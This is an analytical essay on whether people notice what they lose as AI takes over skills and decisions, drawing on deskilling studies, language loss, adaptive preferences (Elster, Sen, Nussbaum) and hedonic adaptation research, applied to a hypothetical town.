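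These results don't necessarily contradict the Polish ones, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors work alone again. If so, doctors could recover the skill, but that would not help patients while the AI stayed in daily use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal to investigate rather than an established effect.

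Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of an immediate effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then took it away without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, which kept 585 participants, people who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of the final problems, against 77 per cent for those who never had it. Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, though participants chose how to use the assistant. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nobody was paid for correct answers, so some of the gap may reflect annoyance at losing the assistant rather than lost ability.

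Using AI doesn't leave everyone worse at working without it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of customer-support agents who kept part of their productivity gains when their AI system went down. It also describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved the junior lawyers' drafting more than the seniors', but on a later task without AI, most of the benefit went to the seniors, and the juniors did no better on average.

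For later generations, never learning a skill may be a greater danger than losing one, because someone who loses a skill can at least remember having had it. The term for this, never-skilling, comes from an article that Riva and colleagues cite. The studies they review mostly cover minutes to weeks, so they provide little evidence about people who grow up with AI.

### Whether people notice their own decline

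Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, suggested that people who work with AI may lose skills without knowing it. Their paper was theoretical, and direct evidence is still limited. The best evidence comes from a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to an AI tutor raised marks in practice by 48 per cent but lowered them by 17 per cent in a later exam without it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, report that the students did not recognise the drop.

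Good results with AI could easily mislead people about their ability. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Those who asked had scored higher with AI than they later did alone, while the other group had scored slightly lower than they later did. People chose whether to ask for help, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. But an employer who saw only the assisted scores would have overrated the people who asked for help, and they may well have overrated themselves.

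Experts can have even less evidence that their skills have declined. A doctor who misses an adenoma gets no sign of it at the time, so her decline would appear only in statistics over hundreds of patients. A hunter who can no longer navigate without GPS finds out much sooner, when the device fails in a snowstorm. Budzyń and colleagues measured what doctors found, but not whether the doctors had noticed any change.

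Maier and colleagues tested whether telling people about their reliance on AI would change it. In an experiment with 704 people practising fractions, some received messages about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their own skill. The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer, and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about half. Offering points for working with less help had no detectable effect. People may have relied on the AI partly because they hadn't realised how it was harming their own skill. But the messages also implied that asking for less help was better, and some people may simply have complied.

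## Lost languages and cultures and what descendants miss

A language is harder to recover than most skills because a woman who learns her grandmother's language needs someone to speak it with, while a hunter can learn to read snowdrifts even if everyone around him uses GPS. Lost languages are also better evidence about regret than most lost skills, because many groups have given one up slowly and their descendants have had time to say whether they mind.

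### How families lose a language

Families often lose a language over about three generations. The first speaks it fluently and learns some of the dominant language for work. The second grows up understanding it but usually replies in the dominant language and speaks that to its children. The third knows a few greetings and perhaps a song.

*Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992), a set of essays in the journal *Language*, describes a community partway through this change. In 1982 the school at Peach Springs, Arizona, interviewed the parents of 157 pupils about the languages they used. Hualapai, the local Native American language, was the main language in the homes of 92 per cent of the pupils. Yet the children mostly spoke English, even at home with adults who mostly spoke Hualapai, so a survey of household languages alone would have missed the problem.

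Michael Krauss, a linguist in Alaska, called a language "moribund" once children stopped learning it, however many adults still spoke it. He counted 149 of the 187 indigenous languages still spoken in the United States and Canada as moribund. Breton had perhaps a million speakers within living memory, but by 1992 very few children spoke it.

Parents can have good reasons to switch their family to the majority language. Suppose 1,000 families speak a minority language. A family that switches gains 10 points from better schooling and jobs and loses 4 in closeness to older relatives, for a net gain of 6. But each switch also weakens the newspapers, songs and ceremonies that all the families value, which takes 0.01 points from every other family. Nobody else notices when one family switches, but if all of them do, each loses about 10 points through the others' choices and ends up about 4 points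 worse off than if everyone had kept the language.

If the side effect were half as large, everyone would end up about 1 point better off, so sensible choices can add up to a loss but don't have to. Real parents may also have given up more than they needed to, since many families believed they had to choose one language even though children can learn two.

### Forced and voluntary shift

Some families had little choice about giving up their language. *Inuktut Vitality as a Protective Factor of Suicide Risk among Nunavut Inuit* (Loggie, 2025) describes how Ireland's national schools, founded in 1831, taught only in English and beat pupils caught speaking Irish. Canada sent 150,000 indigenous children to residential schools, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Canada's aboriginal suicide crisis, lesson on protective power of culture*. Some former pupils recall priests washing children's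 mouths out with soap for speaking their own language.

Other families switched languages for work or status. Krauss noted that Breton and Navajo had recently declined under steady pressure but without a cataclysm. Forced and voluntary shifts often overlap. A man whose teachers beat him for speaking Irish may later raise his children in English because he thinks it will help them, which is a real choice that the beatings helped produce.

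Descendants of residential-school pupils have good reason to be angry about what the schools did, whatever they think of losing the language. People could gradually lose influence to AI without such violence, so the closer precedent is families who switched languages because the other one was more useful.

### The dispute in *Language*

Ken Hale, who organised the 1992 essays, had worked on eight languages that were extinct by then. He argued that modern language loss differs from the small-scale merging of earlier times because politically dominant cultures now overwhelm local ones and reduce the world's intellectual diversity. Krauss thought that 90 per cent of languages would die or stop being passed on in the coming century, because he estimated that only about 600 of the world's 6,000 languages had enough speakers or state support to be safe. He acknowledged that the calculation was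 rough, and it assumed that existing trends would continue.

The phonetician Peter Ladefoged replied in the same journal with *Another view of endangered languages* (1992). He praised the work of Hale and his co-authors but pointed out that Tanzania regarded tribalism as a threat and saw the spread of Swahili as a major part of its effort to build a united nation. He added that linguists who encouraged small languages there might be acting irresponsibly. He also described a speaker of Dahalo, a dying language in Kenya, whose teenage sons understood it but spoke only Swahili. The father was proud that they had been to school and didn't seem to regret the change. In an early form of the objection from paternalism, Ladefoged asked what right he had to tell the man he was wrong.

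Nancy Dorian, who had studied the decline of Gaelic in the Scottish Highlands, answered in 1993 that people should wait to hear from later generations, since grandchildren often regret what their grandparents gave up. The father could speak with authority about his own life and his hopes for his sons, but he couldn't know what his grandchildren would want.

Other writers have since sided with Ladefoged. Kenan Malik argued in a 2000 essay, *Let Them Die*, that languages exist for communication and that people who abandon a small one usually want to join a larger world. The linguist John McWhorter has argued that languages die largely because people come together, and that keeping them all alive might require isolation that few speakers want.

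*Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (Davis, 2026) contrasts two recent writers' views on whether knowledge is lost when a language dies. Smith Galer compares languages to encyclopedias full of irreplaceable information. Krishnan replies that languages also preserve mistakes, such as counting whales as fish, and values that few activists would defend, such as forms of address that mark caste. Davis sympathises with preservation but finds little evidence that losing a language means losing a distinct way of thinking. In one experiment, Russian speakers, who have separate words for light and dark blue, told the two apart 124 milliseconds faster than similar shades of the same blue.

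Much of this argument concerns a language's value to science or to humanity, and good recordings could preserve much of that value. Recordings also matter to some speakers. Tsunoda, a linguist who worked in north-east Australia in the early 1970s, recalls that Alf Palmer, the last fluent speaker of Warrungu, offered to teach him everything and told him to "put it down properly". Neither Palmer nor the Dahalo father can speak for everyone who is losing a language.

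### What descendants say and do

Many descendants want their language back. Māori families opened the first *kōhanga reo*, or language nest, in 1982 so that small children could spend the day immersed in Māori, and within about a decade there were more than 800. New Zealand's 2023 census counted about 214,000 people who could hold an everyday conversation in Māori, up from 186,000 five years earlier. In Wales, about six in ten adults who couldn't speak Welsh said in a 2017–18 government survey that they would like to be able to speak it.

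Saying yes to a survey is much easier than spending years learning a language. In Ireland's 2022 census, 1.87 million people, or 40 per cent of those aged three and over, said they could speak Irish, but only about 72,000 spoke it daily outside education. Most Irish people may prefer English, but the daily figure doesn't show how many would speak Irish if others did, because even someone who would rather speak it needs friends, shopkeepers and colleagues who will do so too. The number of Welsh speakers fell from about 562,000 in 2011 to 538,000 in 2021, despite decades of official support.

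Other descendants appear to feel no loss. Hardly anybody in France campaigns to bring back Gaulish. Davis asks whether English speakers should weep for the English of Chaucer's time, which differs as much from today's English as many endangered languages do from their neighbours. English speakers may not mourn it partly because the language changed gradually, so every generation could talk to its grandparents. When a family switches to another language, grandchildren may be unable to do that. After several more generations, though, nobody remembers the grandparents who spoke the old language, and some descendants would never have been born if their ancestors had stayed in the old community.

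Revival movements therefore show that descendants can regret a loss two or three generations later, even when the people who made the choice were content. As with lost skills, these movements don't show how often this happens.

### Language and suicide in British Columbia

People could also suffer from a loss without connecting their suffering to it. The best-known evidence is a 2007 study, which Loggie describes in detail, in which Darcy Hallett, Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared youth suicide rates in 152 First Nations communities in British Columbia over six years. In 16 of the communities, more than half the members reported conversational knowledge of an indigenous language. One young person died by suicide in those 16, a rate of 13.00 per 100,000, compared with 84 young people in the other 136, a rate of 96.59.

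At the higher rate, the 16 communities would have had about seven youth suicides instead of one, so if the deaths were independent, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But one more death would have doubled their rate. Suicides are also very unevenly spread. Chandler (2011), in *The “Mental” Health of Canada’s Indigenous Children and Youth*, reports that 41 per cent of the province's First Nations bands had no youth suicides in 14 years. Loggie adds that the 50 per cent cut-off was crude because it grouped a community where 49 per cent knew the language with one where nobody did.

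A correlation across communities can't show that language protects anyone. Communities that kept their language may also have suffered less from residential schools, or kept more of their land. Davis suggests that people who are already doing better may be keener to learn their language.

Loggie's study partly addresses this by comparing changes within Inuit communities in Nunavut, which removes the effect of permanent differences between them. Suicide rates tended to fall in communities where more people came to use Inuktut as their main language at home. The association was modest, and some other improvement could have caused both changes.

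Results elsewhere are mixed. Whalen, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Health effects of Indigenous language use and revitalization*, reviewed 130 publications and found that 62.1 per cent of the reported health effects were positive, 16.6 per cent neutral and 21.4 per cent negative. In Australia, one study found no significant link between language use and youth suicide overall. But according to Griffith University's *Indigenous languages and cultural connection may help lower First Nations young people's suicide* (2021), the same study linked more language use to youth suicide rates that were 26 per cent lower in remote regional areas and 34 per cent lower in areas with the most discrimination.

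The Canadian work may also be evidence about the effects of influence itself. Chandler and Lalonde, in *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada’s First Nations*, describe an earlier study that used six markers of what they called cultural continuity, including self-government, land claims and local control of schools, health care and policing. Communities with more of these markers had lower youth suicide rates. Oster, Grier and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations*, suggest that the markers may partly measure self-determination. If so, the lower suicide rates may be partly due to people running their own affairs, though the same doubts about cause apply.

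### When people lose the concepts too

Speakers of a dying language can usually say what they are losing. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear describes a loss that is harder to express. He starts from a remark by Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, about the time after the buffalo disappeared and his people moved to a reservation: "After this nothing happened."

Lear doesn't read this as depression. As Charles Taylor explains in his review for The New York Review of Books, Crow life had centred on hunting and on the wars that protected the hunting grounds. A warrior won honour by "counting coups", for example by planting a stick in front of the enemy and defending it to the death. On the reservation he could still push a stick into the ground, but without the wars, nothing he did would count as a coup. Lear contrasts a diner who can't order a buffalo burger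 because the buffalo have died out with a person in a future without restaurants, where nothing counts as ordering. The Crow were in the second situation, which Lear calls the "real loss of a point of view".

The argument has an obvious difficulty, because Plenty Coups was able to describe what had happened. *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* finds the book unclear about how total the loss was. Lear later gave a more precise definition, quoted in *Wisdom Won from Illness* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), in which people no longer know how to carry their old concepts into the life ahead of them. By that definition, they may still understand an old idea as history but be unable to live by it.

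Suppose no resident of the invented town has ever known a council that decided anything. Schoolchildren could still define "vote" and "budget", much as children today can explain what a knight was. But if someone asked residents whether they missed governing themselves, they might have no idea what they would do with the power. Showing them the index and seeing if they mind would therefore be a weaker test of their contentment. They might understand the fall from 100 to 20 and not mind it, because influence no longer meant anything to them.

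The residents' indifference would be poor evidence that self-government has no value, and it wouldn't show that they secretly want it either. Few people today think they are worse off because they can't become knights, and counting coups belonged to a world of constant war. Someone who thinks the town has lost something valuable needs a reason that doesn't depend on the residents missing it.

Taylor also points out that modern life is less tightly bound together than Crow life was. A violinist who could never play again might still be a parent, a churchgoer or an activist. Residents who no longer governed their town could keep other things that mattered to them, and might still make decisions in families and clubs. How much this would help depends on how far AI had replaced people in families and clubs too.

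The Crow also recovered some purpose. Plenty Coups took a dream as advice to watch and learn from other peoples, and he led the tribe into farming and wary cooperation with the US government. Lear calls this radical hope, meaning hope for a good future that people don't yet have the concepts to describe. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought such cooperation dishonourable. But Plenty Coups encouraged young Crow to go to university, and Crow delegations to Washington kept large territories under Crow control.

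### Flourishing culture, little power

Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous peoples in North America to illustrate relative disempowerment in culture. Indigenous artists blend old and new methods, digital media spread traditional knowledge, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. In some ways these cultures are more expressive than ever, though they remain marginal within modern states. Human culture might end up in a similar position beside a much larger machine culture. Kulveit and colleagues call such an outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", but worry that people would be much less able to steer their culture away from harmful ideas.

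The comparison makes expression seem less dependent on power than it has been. The Hualapai language programme began because a Hualapai principal, the tribal council and the elders wanted it, and the school board made it the core of local schooling in 1981. People with little national influence used the influence they had to protect their culture. If humans kept their songs but lost control of the schools, they might find it hard to keep the songs too.

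Language loss is also a hopeful precedent, but the reason for hope may not apply to AI. People who lose a language usually become full members of a larger human culture that they can help to run, although racism has often kept Indigenous people from being treated as full members. A Breton child who speaks only French can grow up to vote, write novels and become president. The Dahalo speaker's sons could argue with an official in Swahili, perhaps more effectively than their father could in Dahalo.

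People who hand their decisions to AI don't join another community that makes those decisions. They may get better services and more free time, which could be worth a great deal, but these don't replace a say in what happens. They also couldn't count on following Plenty Coups's example. The Crow could learn what American lawyers knew because both were human, and a university education was enough for them to argue their case in Washington.

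## Adaptive preferences: wanting less because less is available

The Dahalo speaker whose sons spoke only Swahili may have thought it over and decided that Swahili would serve them better. Or he may have stopped wanting to pass his language on because he saw no chance of doing so. In that case he had an adaptive preference, one that a person forms or changes in response to having few options. He would sound equally content either way, but his contentment would be much weaker evidence that he had lost nothing if his preference were adaptive.

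### Elster's fox

The social theorist Jon Elster set out the idea of adaptive preferences in a 1982 essay, *Sour grapes*, and developed it in a 1983 book with the same title. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and tells himself that they are sour. Someone who judges outcomes only by how well they satisfy people's wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so it would be circular to use his indifference to justify keeping them from him.

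On Elster's account, wanting things that are out of reach is hard to bear, and an unconscious process relieves the fox's strain by making them less attractive. In what Elster calls character planning, by contrast, a person sees that she is frustrated and deliberately trains herself to want what she can get, as the Stoics advised. She usually learns to enjoy what she has, whereas the fox disparages what he can't have. People who adapt as he does often end up wanting even less than they could get.

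People also change what they want by learning. A farm worker who moves to a city and comes to prefer it may have found out what city life is like. To check, Elster would ask what happens if he goes back to the farm. If his old preference returns simply because he is there again, he probably just gets used to wherever he lives. Precommitment also differs from adaptive preferences, because the preference comes before the restriction. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim, but they already wanted to stay together.

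Wishful thinking changes what people believe about their situation, while adaptation changes how much they value it. An employee who misses a promotion may mistakenly say that her bosses fear her talent, which is wishful thinking. If she says that the top job isn't worth having, she may have adapted.

Elster admits that he can't define in general when a want is a person's own, but he offers a way to rule out adaptation. If someone wants to do something, is free to do it, is free not to do it and knows this, then a lack of options didn't produce the want. The test depends on what people are free to do, which is much easier to establish than whether they could have wanted something else.

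A want that passes this test may still not deserve respect, since it could come from addiction or advertising. Failing the test also doesn't prove that a want is adaptive. By year 40, the people in the invented town can't in practice recover the influence they have lost, so all of them fail, including any who would have chosen to delegate even with every option available.

Elster also tentatively suggests looking for reversed rankings as a sign of adaptation. Suppose that in year 0 a resident's first choice is an elected council that decides, her second is a citizens' panel that can veto the AI, and her third is a complaints line. The council and the panel later disappear. If she stops caring about the difference between the council and the panel, she may simply see no point in comparing things she can't have. But if she now ranks the complaints line above the council, her wants have changed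 more than the new situation required, and Elster would suspect adaptation.

Discontent can be a good sign on this view, because people who want many things they can't have probably haven't fitted their wants to their options. Elster cites a finding that American soldiers in the Second World War were more frustrated about promotion in the branches where it was more common. Frequent promotions may have raised false hopes, or soldiers with little chance of promotion may have stopped wanting it while those with a real chance started wanting it again. If the second explanation is right, a town that gave some decisions back to residents should expect more complaints at first.

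### Sen and Nussbaum on contented deprivation

Elster objects that adaptive preferences are not autonomous. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes this from the objection of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who approach the subject through their work on poverty and the position of women. They argue that people can be badly deprived and still report being satisfied, so satisfaction is a poor measure of how well their lives are going.

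Sen (1987) argues in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that people with little hope of improvement can avoid disappointment by wanting only what seems feasible and taking pleasure in small mercies. A poor woman in rural India who is asked about her own welfare may answer about her family's, or find the question unintelligible. That attitude helps an unequal division of food and medical care persist, because the person who gets less doesn't object.

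Sen uses deaths to measure deprivation without relying on whether people complain. With similar food and care, women tend to outlive men. India had about 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had 102. At the African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. Sen also thought such attitudes could change, and cited a study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad. Most had more money to spend and more say in how to spend it, and many felt they should have an income of their own.

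Nussbaum gives a similar example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but didn't think their conditions were unhealthy and didn't protest. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss how they lived, they began to demand clean water and electricity.

Nussbaum's account is broader than Elster's. The fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but a girl who grows up expecting no schooling may never have wanted any, and Nussbaum counts this as adaptation too. She also accepts that people are often right to drop a wish, as children do when they stop wanting to fly like birds. She tells harmful adjustments from healthy ones by using a list of things that everyone should have a real opportunity to do or be.

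### What the Indian health surveys show

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out at Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In Sen's account, nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Widows in Bengal were among the poorest and worst-treated people, so Sen thought it very unlikely that they were really so much healthier.

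The contrast has several possible explanations. Women often married older men, so the widows may have been younger than the widowers. Healthy widowers could remarry more easily than widows could, which would leave sicker men among the widowers surveyed. Some widows may have known they were ill and seen no point in telling a stranger. Relatives may also have answered for some of the women, a problem that *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2022) notes in Indian health surveys generally.

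Sen later compared how much illness people reported in different Indian states. Kerala had the highest literacy in India and a life expectancy of about 74 years, yet its people reported by far the most illness. Bihar, which had poor schools and clinics, reported the least. Americans reported even higher rates of the same diseases than Keralans did. Sen concluded that people with education and access to doctors better recognise when they are ill. Srinivasan and colleagues confirm that the gap between these states persisted across decades of national surveys.

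Age could explain some of it. People in Kerala live longer, so more of them are old. A study of Kerala that Srinivasan and colleagues review found that the odds of reporting illness were about four times as high among people over 60 as among young adults. It also found that richer Keralans were 41 per cent more likely to report illness than the poorest. This fits Sen's explanation, but the rich may also have had more of the diseases that come with affluence.

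Comparisons of individuals across India are mostly evidence against Sen's view that deprived people fail to notice their illnesses. If he were right, people with the least schooling should report fewer illnesses. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, found in three national surveys that people with no education had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting an illness compared with the most educated. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey. But poor people could still be sicker than they report.

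In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's answers about their health with medical test results and found that people substantially under-reported both high blood pressure and lung disease. But high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so people can be unaware of it without having adapted to anything.

*Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (Jyani, Prinja and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing adaptation itself. The study described the same health conditions to 2,311 adults in five Indian states and asked how many years of life they would give up to be perfectly healthy instead. Someone who considers ten years in pain equal to seven in full health values life in pain at 0.7. Neither schooling nor wealth predicted the answers. People who were already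 ill rated the conditions as worse than healthy people did, although adaptation should have made the conditions seem more bearable to them. Answers differed between Indian states, which leaves some room for Sen's idea, but the study included neither Kerala nor Bihar.

Most of this evidence also concerns beliefs more than wants. A widow who takes constant exhaustion to be normal is mistaken about her health, whereas one who knows she is ill but no longer wants a doctor, because none will ever come, has an adaptive preference. Health surveys cover illness, so they could detect the first woman's mistake but would miss that the second has stopped wanting a doctor. Sen's argument that satisfaction can hide deprivation is still plausible, since it requires only that some people adjust their wants in this way, but the surveys don't show how many do.

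### Contented residents who haven't adapted

The same distinctions matter in the town. Suppose in year 40 several residents say in a survey that they are content to let the AI settle the budget.

A 25-year-old woman thinks that councils have always approved whatever the AI proposed, and does not know that voting once mattered. Because she has a false belief about what is possible, nobody can say whether she has adapted until she learns that residents used to decide. If she is then indifferent, Elster would have little reason to call her preference adaptive, because she never went from wanting the power to not wanting it. Nussbaum might still call it adaptive, because the woman grew up without knowing that residents could have that power.

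A retired bus driver who campaigned for years to restore the council's powers is now resigned to their loss. He still wants them back and would vote to restore them, but he has stopped campaigning because he thinks it is hopeless. His neighbour has lowered her expectations. She once assumed that the council would reject ten of the AI's proposals a year and now expects one, so she is pleased when it rejects two, though she would still prefer ten. Both might tick "content" on a form, but asking what they would choose if they could would show that their preferences have not changed.

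A nurse spent four years on the council and then several years leaving everything to the AI, which she found restful. She has tried both, so on Elster's account her preference deserves more weight than that of someone who has tried only one. But if she delegated in year 5, when she could still change her mind, she may have learned less about what it is like to delegate without that choice.

A shopkeeper wants both a working council and fast repairs, but she can't have both, so she picks the repairs. This is a trade-off, and she still wants a say. *Adaptive Preferences*, a study of lay opinions about a woman who endures domestic violence, describes a dispute over much harder cases of this kind. Some theorists think that a woman who accepts abuse must be irrational or lack autonomy, while others think that accepting it can be a sound response if her alternatives are worse. She may have judged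 her options correctly and still want better ones.

The clearest case of adaptation would be a former councillor who loved budget debates but, soon after the council lost its powers, decided that the debates had always been a tedious waste of time, even though he had learned nothing new about them.

### Is there anything wrong with adapting?

Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational. A singer who fails every audition might take a job as a teacher and come to prefer it. She has adjusted to what was possible, and it would be odd to tell her she should have stayed miserable. Bruckner would judge such preferences by the person's own appraisal, so if the singer thinks about her love of teaching and stands by it, she has good reason to act on it.

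This is right about the singer, and it rules out any theory that condemns adaptation as such. But people may appraise a preference by standards that have also adapted. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing taught her to value obedience. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but on reflection she disapproves of her own reluctance. Her disapproval matches the values she was taught, and her reluctance may be the healthier response.

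People may also keep the name of a standard while changing its meaning. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some people make this mistake about their reasons for a new preference. A resident who has always said she values "having a say" might once have meant a vote on the budget and now mean that the AI answers her complaints politely. She would sincerely report that she still has what she values.

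Colburn offers a way to accept the singer's preference while still objecting to the fox's. He points out that Elster never draws a clear line between adaptation and character planning. The difference can't just be that adaptation is unconscious, because people don't consciously decide to be hungry either. Colburn thinks the problem is covert influence, meaning that the true explanation of the preference is one the person has to be unaware of. The singer can say that she came to love teaching because nobody would hire her to sing, and go on loving it, but the fox can't comfortably say that he thinks the grapes are sour because he can't reach them.

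Dale Dorsey made a more radical objection in 2017. He argued that if something is wrong with the standard examples of adaptive preferences, it can't be that they are adaptive. Suppose two residents enjoy the same quiet life without politics, one because she always has and the other because she adjusted to losing the council. If the life is good for the first, it is hard to see why it should be bad for the second. If it is bad for both, the life itself is bad, and the second woman's adjustment doesn't help explain why.

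The best reply is that adaptation makes someone's contentment weaker evidence that her way of life is good for her, since she might have been content anyway. Outsiders often can't tell directly whether it is good for her, so they rely on what she says. Suppose an observer thinks delegation is equally likely to be good or bad for the town's residents. If it is good, 90 per cent of them will be content. If it is bad and people don't adapt, 30 per cent will be. When a randomly chosen resident says she is content, the observer should raise the chance that delegation is good from 50 to 75 per cent. But if adaptation would leave 80 per cent content even with a bad arrangement, the same answer should raise it only to about 53 per cent.

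Dorsey could accept all of this, because it treats adaptation as a reason to look harder at the person's life, not as a flaw in the preference. Elster goes further. He imagines that the Industrial Revolution made people's wants grow faster than their incomes, so that their average satisfaction fell from, say, 60 to 50, but nobody who had lived in the new world wanted to go back. Adding up satisfaction would count this as a loss. Elster thinks it could still be an improvement, because people had stopped limiting their wants to fit their poverty, and he compares the alternative to handing out tranquillisers.

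If he is right, the town could also go wrong in the other direction, with satisfaction rising from 50 to 60 as people want less. Dorsey might answer that Elster values autonomy, which people can lose in many ways besides adaptation. That is a fair point, but it doesn't answer Elster's original complaint about the fox. If a council abolished its own powers and residents stopped missing them only because they were gone, the council couldn't use that to defend its decision. The decision might still be good, but the council would need another reason for it.

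### Facts to find out about a contented AI user

Imagine an accountant who has let an AI write all her letters and advice to clients for three years. She says she prefers it and wouldn't go back. Several facts would help establish whether her preference is adaptive.

| What to find out | Suggests adaptation | Suggests something else |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she can stop, and knows it | Her firm requires AI drafts, or she can no longer write the advice herself | She could write her own letters tomorrow at little cost |
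| When she lost interest in writing | Soon after she lost the chance to do it | Before she ever used the AI |
| What she believes about the alternative | She knows what writing her own letters would involve and has stopped valuing it | She wrongly thinks that clients would get worse advice |
| What she would choose if nothing else changed | The AI, though she used to love writing | Her own letters, if they took no longer |
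| Whether her preference survives learning where it came from | She drops it, or can keep it only by denying the explanation | She accepts the explanation and still prefers the AI |

The answers won't always agree. Many people who use an AI assistant today know they could stop if they wanted to, so by Elster's test their preferences wouldn't count as adaptive, even if they had other bad reasons for relying on it. If the accountant's firm has made the AI compulsory, she isn't free to stop, but she might have wanted to use it anyway. Only her earlier preferences could show that.

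Those preferences are hard to establish afterwards, because she may misremember how much she enjoyed writing. The best evidence would be what she said or did before the AI arrived, such as whether she wrote difficult letters herself or passed them to a colleague whenever she could.

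## Why satisfaction and well-being measures can miss lost influence

Judging whether the accountant's preference is adaptive requires several facts about her past. But governments and companies that want to know how millions of people are doing usually just ask how satisfied they are. The answers reveal a lot of misfortune but may reveal little about lost influence.

One reason is hedonic adaptation, the return of reported happiness towards its earlier level after a lasting change. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described a "hedonic treadmill" in 1971, on which people judge each new experience against what they are used to, so that they need a constant supply of good news to stay pleased. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, set out a later version by Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein, in which a person's response to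 her circumstances is

*u* = *c* + *f*(*X* − *A*)

Here *X* is her circumstances and *A* is her adaptation level, the circumstances she is used to. *A* moves part of the way towards *X* in each period, as the reference point did in the earlier model of the town. The constant *c* allows for things that feel good or bad no matter how used to them people are. Her response can fade because *A* catches up with *X*, or because *f* flattens, making her less sensitive to any difference. A resident whose adaptation level had fallen would be delighted to get a small power back, while one who had become less sensitive would hardly care.

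Suppose *c* is zero and each point of perceived loss lowers residents' satisfaction by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the earlier model the perceived loss settles at 8 points, so satisfaction is 0.8 lower in both year 20 and year 40, even though influence falls from 60 to 20 over that period. If the decline then stops, satisfaction rises by about 0.7 over the next eight years, although residents regain no influence. A satisfaction survey would therefore reflect how fast residents were losing influence, but not how much they had lost in total.

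### Lottery winners and accident victims

The most famous study of adaptation is much weaker than its reputation suggests. In 1978 Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 people who had experienced neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

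Luhmann and Intelisano reject the common reading of this study as proof that neither event makes much difference. The groups were too small to detect a modest benefit from winning, and the gap between the accident victims and the comparison group was large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Brickman's team was struck that the victims scored above the middle of the scale, but that doesn't mean they had recovered.

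The researchers also had no scores from before the accidents. The victims rated their past happiness at 4.41, against 3.32 for the comparison group, and nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to nostalgia.

To measure adaptation properly, researchers need to follow the same people before and after an event and compare them with similar people who didn't experience it. Without that comparison, people can seem to have adapted completely to marriage, because their satisfaction tends to return to its level before the wedding. But in one study that Luhmann and Intelisano describe, the satisfaction of similar unmarried people fell over the same years, so marriage seems to have kept people more satisfied than they would otherwise have been.

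### Losses that people don't get used to

Large panel surveys, which interview the same people every year, have made this kind of study possible. For *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), the psychologist Richard Lucas and colleagues used one that followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied, and on average they recovered only partly, even after finding work. Having been unemployed before didn't make it any easier the next time.

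Lucas also followed 679 people for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Their happiness dropped and showed little recovery, and a second panel gave a similar result. Economists who used a different statistical method on one of the same datasets found considerable adaptation, so the extent of adaptation is disputed. *Life satisfaction 18 months and 10 years following spinal cord injury* reports that in New Zealand, 67 per cent of people were satisfied with life 18 months after the injury and 78 per cent after ten years.

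Poverty is a closer test of Sen's worry about contented deprivation. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014) studied almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their income was less than 60 per cent of the median. People with incomes at half that poverty line rated their lives about 0.35 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than they did when they were not poor. Scores fell when people became poor and mostly stayed down for as long as they remained poor. The main exception, after five years in poverty, was women who had been 60 or older when they became poor.

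The result could have been misleading if resilient people adapted to poverty and also escaped it sooner, leaving only the unhappiest in the long-term figures. Clark and colleagues checked this by excluding shorter spells of poverty, and still found no adaptation.

This is good evidence against the idea that people can get used to anything. But it doesn't refute Sen, because the study could measure adaptation only in people who became poor during the study, and they knew what they had lost. Sen was mostly writing about people who had been deprived for so long that they expected nothing else. Residents born in the town in year 20 would be more like the people Sen described.

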